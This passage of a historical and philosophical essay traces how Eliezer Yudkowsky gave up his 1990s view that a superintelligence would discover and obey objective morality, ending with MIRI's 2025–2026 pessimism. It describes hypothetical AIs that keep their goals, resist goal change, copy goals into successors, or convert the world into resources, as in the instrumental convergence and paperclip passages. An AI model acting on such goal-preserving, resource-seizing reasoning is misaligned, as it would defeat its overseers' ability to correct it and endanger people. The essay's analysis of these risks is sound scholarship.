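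Carlsmith is wary of such multipliers. If the same things are valuable under two hypotheses and only the explanation of their value differs, he thinks it natural to say that a life matters equally under both. He adds that a person who gives extra weight to more imposing kinds of value may have to give still more to the commands of a god. He tests the idea with two buttons. One saves a single life if the special facts exist, and the other saves a larger number if they do not. A person who assigns a 10% probability to the special facts, 1% to ordinary natural value and 89% to nihilism should prefer a 10% chance of saving one life to a 90% chance of saving nine. With a tenfold multiplier for the special facts, the same person should prefer it even to a 90% chance of saving 99.

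MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are more open to the idea that one theory can have higher stakes than another. They describe a man who thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare and then decides that the two are equal. He may conclude that animals matter more than he had thought, or that humans matter less. His choices between humans and animals would be the same either way, but the stakes would differ. They recommend dividing one's credence among the versions of a theory according to how plausible each is.

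This is hard to do for Yudkowsky's objective morality because he claimed to know nothing about its content, so there is no agreed item, such as the value of a life, that could be used to line up the scales. Declaring objective value infinitely weighty would not help. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out, a person should also give some tiny credence to any given act being infinitely wrong, and the sum of an infinite good and an infinite evil is undefined. The table therefore shows that Yudkowsky's ranking does not follow from ignorance about the meaning of life, but it does not prove that building is the worse choice.

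### Finding the answer

Even if objective value exists, the argument works only if building a superintelligence is worth more than not building one, and an unknown goal gives no reason to think it is. Building might be worth, say, 10 if the goal is a universe full of thought, and −10 if the goal is a universe that minds leave undisturbed. If the two goals are equally likely, the average is zero. A superintelligence might discover that the second goal was correct, but only after it had been built.

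Yudkowsky's best reply is that knowledge and ability are useful for most goals, so unusual goals like the second should not count for much. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later developed this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones because these help with almost any goal. But Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, since both make an agent more likely to get what it wants. By this reasoning, people who do not yet know what is worth doing have a reason to survive until they find out. They should also want any powerful mind they create to share their aim, because a superintelligence adds to their abilities only if it is working on the same problem.

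To find an objective morality, a superintelligence would need to be able to recognise one. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, a reader who had once shared his view argued that nobody can program a search for objective morality without specifying what counts as finding it. People can look for things they can't define, the commenter wrote, because they already have preferences and criteria they can't put into words, but a blank-slate AI has none. Yudkowsky had compared moral truths to the speed of light, but physicists can measure the speed of light, and he described no comparable check for a moral claim. A general test of validity, like the one in mathematics that can confirm theorems nobody has thought of yet, would not be enough, because proofs start from axioms and consistency alone can't determine whether suffering is bad or good.

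Another objection came from a LessWrong commenter, replying to the enthusiast who had announced the real meaning of life. The commenter asked why an AI with no goals would carry out the calculation at all. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument could reply that a program needs no motive to run, just as a pocket calculator adds without wanting to. But an AI that works out expected values will act on them only if its programmers have also given it a rule such as "do whatever scores highest". That rule functions as a supergoal, and the AI did not arrive at it by reasoning. The commenter also allowed that the AI might have a minimal goal, such as completing the calculation. But learning that another goal would earn a higher score would give the AI no reason to adopt it, because the AI would still be judging by the goal it already had.

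Human readers differ because they have wishes before they start reasoning. A person's desire to do whatever is right gives them a motive for the calculation, and the claim that a mind can reason from nothing to a goal does not strengthen that motive.

### Acting on the answer

Even a superintelligence that knew what was right might not do it. The best-known statement of this problem is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

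Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument does not depend on Hume. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey, a very intelligent agent might lack a faculty needed for full understanding, or might have other desires strong enough to override the moral ones. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

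Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must name a goal that no efficient agent could have. They must also accept that a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail, and that no training or evolution could produce one. He admits that this does not prove the thesis for the machines people could actually build, and claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals.

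Yudkowsky's claim was about what a seed AI would become, so a list of possible minds does not directly refute it. But Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis counters his argument that reasoned goals would outlast all others through repeated redesign. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that a successor without this goal will make fewer, so it has a reason to copy the goal into each new version. In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also argues that builders with immoral aims would do everything they could to stop their machine from drifting towards morality. If all superintelligences end up with the same values, these efforts must fail even when the builders foresee the drift.

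Moral realists have a better answer than insisting that clever minds are good. Kahane points out that what people care about follows fairly closely what they believe to be valuable. He gives two explanations, and either would suit a realist. Beliefs about value may be enough to make people care, or people may have a standing desire for whatever is good, which their beliefs then direct. If the first explanation is true of all minds, a superintelligence that discovered the good would want it. But Kahane's evidence is about human psychology, and the second explanation fits it just as well. An AI's designers could leave out a standing desire for the good.

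Some critics try to derive morality from agency itself. Armstrong cites A. Kornai, who builds on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues, roughly, that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim freedom and well-being for themselves, and cannot consistently deny the same claim to other agents. If the argument works, it would protect people from a consistent superintelligence. It would also undercut the FAQ's argument, because humans would have found a substantial part of objective morality without help. The disputed step is from "I need this" to "others ought to let me have it", since a paperclip maximiser can believe the first without the second and plan just as well.

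A realist may also say that a mind blind to moral reasons is not fully rational, however well it plans. Bostrom can accept this, since his thesis is about intelligence in the narrower sense, as is the FAQ's argument from feedback. That argument gives a reason to expect machines that are better at designing machines, but no reason to expect moral insight to come with this ability. Carlsmith thinks the more credible forms of realism do predict that intelligent aliens and AIs with enough opportunity to reflect would tend to agree about values, as one expects them to agree about mathematics. Testing this prediction by building a superintelligence would be dangerous, since people would learn that it was false only after creating a mind that did not share their values.

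In 2008 Yudkowsky traced his mistake to how he had understood the word "should". He had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every mind would be what people mean by "right". The second assumption can be false even if the first is true. For example, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that nearly every capable agent would have a reason to acquire resources, but this does not make acquiring them right.

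Yudkowsky also explained why he had not examined his argument more closely. He thought he had shown that he could ignore the possibility of a meaningless life, so he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. He was good at refuting other people's arguments, and thought he would have found the gap in his own if he had examined it as severely.

### Present-day defenders

The LessWrong enthusiast still considers the derivation sound and thinks Yudkowsky gave it up because of irrational beliefs. A sympathiser similarly wrote, in a reply to another reader of the FAQ, that Yudkowsky had let emotions guide his logic. Neither explains how an AI would test for moral truth or why it would act on it, and the argument needs both steps even if Yudkowsky changed his mind for bad reasons.

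The reader who received that reply admires the old reasoning but calls the Singularity an extreme threat to humanity's existence. By the FAQ's logic, this threat matters only if human survival turns out to be part of the unknown goal, yet the reader already worries about it without knowing whether it is.

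## How Yudkowsky gave the view up

### Default goals

In February 1999, in the exchange where Yudkowsky set out his formal derivation, Bostrom offered him a compromise. Programmers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leave their intellects otherwise unrestricted. If there was an objective morality, the superintelligences would discover it and change the default. Bostrom would eventually let them rewrite their own motivations too, but only once they knew exactly what they were doing. He compared this to not letting a small child experiment with dangerous drugs.

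Bostrom was arguing from Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would drop any goal it found to be mistaken. If that belief is right, the default protects people if there is no objective value, and loses nothing if there is. In the earlier table, building a superintelligence was worth −100 if there is no objective value but lives matter to the people living them. If the default raises that figure to 5, the expected value of building rises from −29 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, compared with 0.2 for not building.

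Yudkowsky answered, "As a rational outcome of the debate, I'd be happy." But he would be a lot happier if the programmers adjusted the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb so that it reasoned its way to the goals they wanted. He still objected to built-in goals on engineering grounds, because they might conflict with reasoned ones. He also thought that an AI would be careful about changing its goals if it understood that a mistake could mean "unbounded catastrophe". He thought this caution would be enough until the AI became superintelligent, when "fallibility is no longer an issue". He did not explain why a superintelligence would be infallible.

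By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about defaults. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, criticised his idea of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would oversee the world as an operating system runs a computer. Atkins argued that moral questions are not questions of fact unless their underlying values are objective, and that the central value of such a system would probably be arbitrary. Yudkowsky, who had held in 1998 that moral questions are questions of truth, replied, "That is one of two possibilities."

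In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals to carry out if there was no "meaning of life". He called this a "split-case" design, with one case for objective morality and one for subjective morality. Like Bostrom's design, it has the AI follow the objective morality if it finds there is one and the programmers' default if it finds there isn't. The two designs may differ while the AI is still looking for the answer. Bostrom's AI would respect human rights during the search, but Yudkowsky did not say what would protect people during that time.

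He thought the design would work because he had the same goals himself. When he had thought interim goals were sufficient, he would have said he had no others. He had since added a subjective case to his own goals without sliding back, which gave him "some confidence" that an AI would not slide back either. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one human being, who had wishes before he began to reason about them. Yudkowsky had just told Atkins that a seed AI would understand people quite differently from how humans do, by simulating emotions it did not have. A mind that different might also treat its default goals differently.

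### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky began the September message by conceding that he would have to write a web page about Friendly AI, his name for an AI deliberately designed to be good for people and to stay that way. The page grew to nearly the length of a book. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's own goals. Yudkowsky wrote that AIs and humans would differ psychologically in ways that are "subject to our design decisions", and that the future of humanity was at stake. In 1998 he had mainly feared what would happen if programmers tried to supply an AI's morality, but by 2001 he thought they were responsible for designing a mind that would be good for people.

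Yudkowsky kept some of his old hope that an AI could correct its makers. A perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would do the friendly thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them had. If a later researcher worked out a better design based on an utterly different philosophy, the AI would rebuild itself to match. This was an ideal, before any of the compromises of real design. But even this ideal AI would fit people's intuitive sense of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans". Human survival was now a requirement, whereas the FAQ's argument had left it for the superintelligence to decide.

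Yudkowsky illustrated the new approach with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. It would get the value it places on life from the people and use its knowledge of the facts to act on that value.

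He also answered a sceptic who imagines an AI that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, converts the whole solar system into computers and kills everyone. He pointed out that the story alarms people only because they already know this would be unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand the judgement they use to see that, he thought, there might be no need to compromise. This reply covers only part of the problem, because an AI could understand human judgement perfectly and still not care about it.

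Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence built. In his chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

### Where the question comes from

Yudkowsky recommended the FAQ in January 2002 but called it "substantially outdated", and two days later he gave "Creating Friendly AI" as the reason. He did not identify a mistake in the FAQ in either message.

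On 29 January, in a thread about getting up in the morning, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that one way to answer "What is the meaning of life?" is to understand what makes humans ask it. Evolution had no deeper intentions, yet it accidentally produced creatures who look for a meaning of life "instead of being content with their inbuilt goals". He argued that anyone who cannot explain how that happened does not understand the question and cannot even be sure that it has no real answer. He ended by saying that he really had to update the FAQ.

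In 1998 he had dismissed evolved desires as "genetic puppet strings" and looked for a goal that came from logic alone. He now thought the most important thing evolution had given people was the ability to reason and argue about morality. That ability mattered much more to him than the particular morals people started with. He had not ruled out an objective answer, but he expected to learn about the question by studying the people who ask it.

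### What people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should at first act on what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky summarizes this as what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, thought more quickly, were closer to our own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, though his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

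To do this for everyone, the AI would have to predict how people's wishes would change and where they would agree. Yudkowsky used three measures of how reliable such a prediction is:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

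All three count more heavily against doing something than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Like the FAQ, this plan leaves a moral question to a superintelligence. But the answer now depends on facts about human minds, which the AI can study, and the programmers have to specify what it is looking for. The AI proposed in 1998 was supposed to act on an unknown goal however little it knew about it. Under the new plan, if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI "does not guess" but calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

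The weak point is the method of prediction. Yudkowsky admitted that someone could apply the name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Less absurd procedures might also give different answers, and he called his three measures ad hoc. He thought the hardest part was designing a stable goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident, rather than choosing a good task. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might wipe them out by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

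### The turning points he remembered

In 2008 Yudkowsky described this change in a series of blog posts, giving his former selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2000". In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he traced it to a thought he had in 2000, that even if life is meaningless, some people might prefer an AI not to kill them. He could have dismissed this at once by his own premises, because if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either.

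He didn't dismiss it, because he had believed that nobody on Earth could have a justified conflict of interest over the Singularity. People who wanted to live even in a meaningless universe would have a motive to oppose his project and back one that respected their wish. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky worked for, and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret helping him, so he set out to design a "fallback morality". He expected a small repair, but the work made him think for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine. He credited his later change of view to this practice, not to his reasons for starting.

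*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes a later turning point. In 2002 Yudkowsky was thinking about two things that produce complicated designs, human intelligence and natural selection. He was also writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. With this third example, he saw that all three were what he called "optimization processes", things that steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. People readily wonder whether a mind with a goal will be wise enough to choose a better one, but it makes little sense to wonder that about the effect in his story, because it had no mind.

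Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This follows from the derivation, because an AI with no information about its goal does whatever helps with almost any goal, and keeps doing so for as long as the goal is unknown.

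The commenter Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and had seen no evidence that minds become optimization processes as they modify themselves. If that is right, the insight can't be used to predict what every AI will do. But the insight still undermines the FAQ's argument, which needs superintelligences to do what is right, not just to be good at steering outcomes.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described what followed from this in late 2002. He realised he had to stop planning to write code and say that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He thought it would be vain to announce that he had almost destroyed the world, but he also refused to excuse himself for having no working program, since he had intended to build one. He had known in theory that his project might fail, but had believed it about as much as a teenager who won't wear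 a seat belt believes in car crashes.

### Acting on a best guess

The main lesson Yudkowsky drew was that people may use vague ideas while they look for better ones, but may not stake everything on them. He had thought that with so many lives at risk, he had to act on the best ideas he had. In the 2008 post on the folly of youth, he rejected this: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." He applied the same criticism to the cancellation of nihilism, which had let him put the meaning of life into a formula as a single unknown and carry on as though he had dealt with it.

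Taken literally, the lesson conflicts with expected value, since a decision to wait is also a guess. The two fit together when waiting brings knowledge and a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a good superintelligence is worth 100, a bad one −100 and none 0, and a design has an even chance of being good. Building it now is worth 0. If waiting reveals which kind it is, people build it only if it is good, and waiting is worth 50. Now add a probability *d* that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, also worth −100. The value of waiting becomes

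50 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d* = 50 − 150*d*

Waiting is better if *d* is below one third. In the 1990s Yudkowsky thought this danger was very large, because he expected weapons based on nanotechnology. His later principle of not proceeding until one knows "that the ground is safe" does not cover a case where waiting is also deadly.

Readers of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* raised a similar problem. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a cautious group would probably come second. Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Carl Shulman took a middle position, writing that the argument that one's rivals are even more reckless is not wrong in itself but goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Yudkowsky answered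 Legg that making an AI do the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", so nobody can build the machine first and add friendliness afterwards.

### Memory and documents

Yudkowsky gave good reasons to treat his recollections with care. He refused to reread his old writing, and he wrote in 2008 that people who had been there had already corrected him once and that he was unsure what order events had happened in, "let alone what year". He was also telling the story to teach lessons, which may have affected what he included.

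The evidence best supports his memory of 2000. The split-case design in the September message is the same as the fallback morality he described in 2008, including the condition that life turns out to have no meaning. He did not explain in the message why he had changed his mind, so the story about Brian Atkins rests only on his memory. In the 2008 account, he described the idea as simply occurring to him and did not mention that Bostrom had proposed something very similar in February 1999. He may have forgotten Bostrom's proposal, or the idea may have seemed new once he had his own reason to care about it.

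The name "Eliezer1997" is better understood as covering what Yudkowsky believed over several years than as a date. In February 1997 he had only a loose version of the argument that one can set nihilism aside. He wrote in the September 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that the relative probabilities of a meaningful and a meaningless life do not matter, but the surviving step-by-step derivations date from December 1998 and February 1999. As he later remembered, he did call one of them a "formal result" in 1999. He partly allowed for the later date in his 2008 posts, where he wrote that "Eliezer1997" developed the argument "after some debate had passed" and that he was much the same in 2000.

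Yudkowsky also recalled thinking of the Singularity as invulnerable, but the documents are more mixed. In 1998 he accepted that it might bring a painful death to everyone he loved, and he described an AI whose badly chosen values could create a hell. His phrase "unbounded catastrophe" dates from early 1999. But he expected the worst failures to come from programmers interfering with the AI's goals, so he could believe such failures were possible and still trust an AI that reasoned freely. It is unclear from the documents whether these dangers felt real to him.

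The date of the final break is the least certain. In Yudkowsky's account, a sudden realisation in late 2002 ended a long retreat. One commenter on the 2008 posts thought most of the break had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when "Creating Friendly AI" came out in late 2000 or early 2001. Version 1.0 is from June 2001, though drafts circulated before it. Worley (2026), in *Giving Up on Saving the World*, recalls that talking with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI in the summer of 2001 persuaded him to devote his life to the risks of superintelligence. Though recorded twenty-five years later, this memory fits the warning in "Creating Friendly AI" that the future of humanity was at stake. Yudkowsky remembered that in 2001 he recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure". The texts of 2000 to 2002 show him giving up parts of the old view one at a time, though he may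 also have had the sudden realisation he described.

### His position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that the strategy of his institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was "death with dignity". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes him as saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, "or even try very hard".

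*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods, but says an aggressive policy response could still prevent this. In 2001, by contrast, Yudkowsky had marked regulation as a negative.

In September 2025 MIRI (2025) announced the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its central claim, as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, so it makes no exception for builders with good intentions. According to another post on MIRI's blog that month, even if a single international project worked under tight controls and all other development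 were banned, by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies.

Yudkowsky still held this position in 2026. In August he debated the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving at a conference. He said he expected aligning a superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*, LessWrong). On 16 September, "In celebration of still being alive and fighting", Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away a thousand electronic copies of their book to mark its anniversary (2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*).
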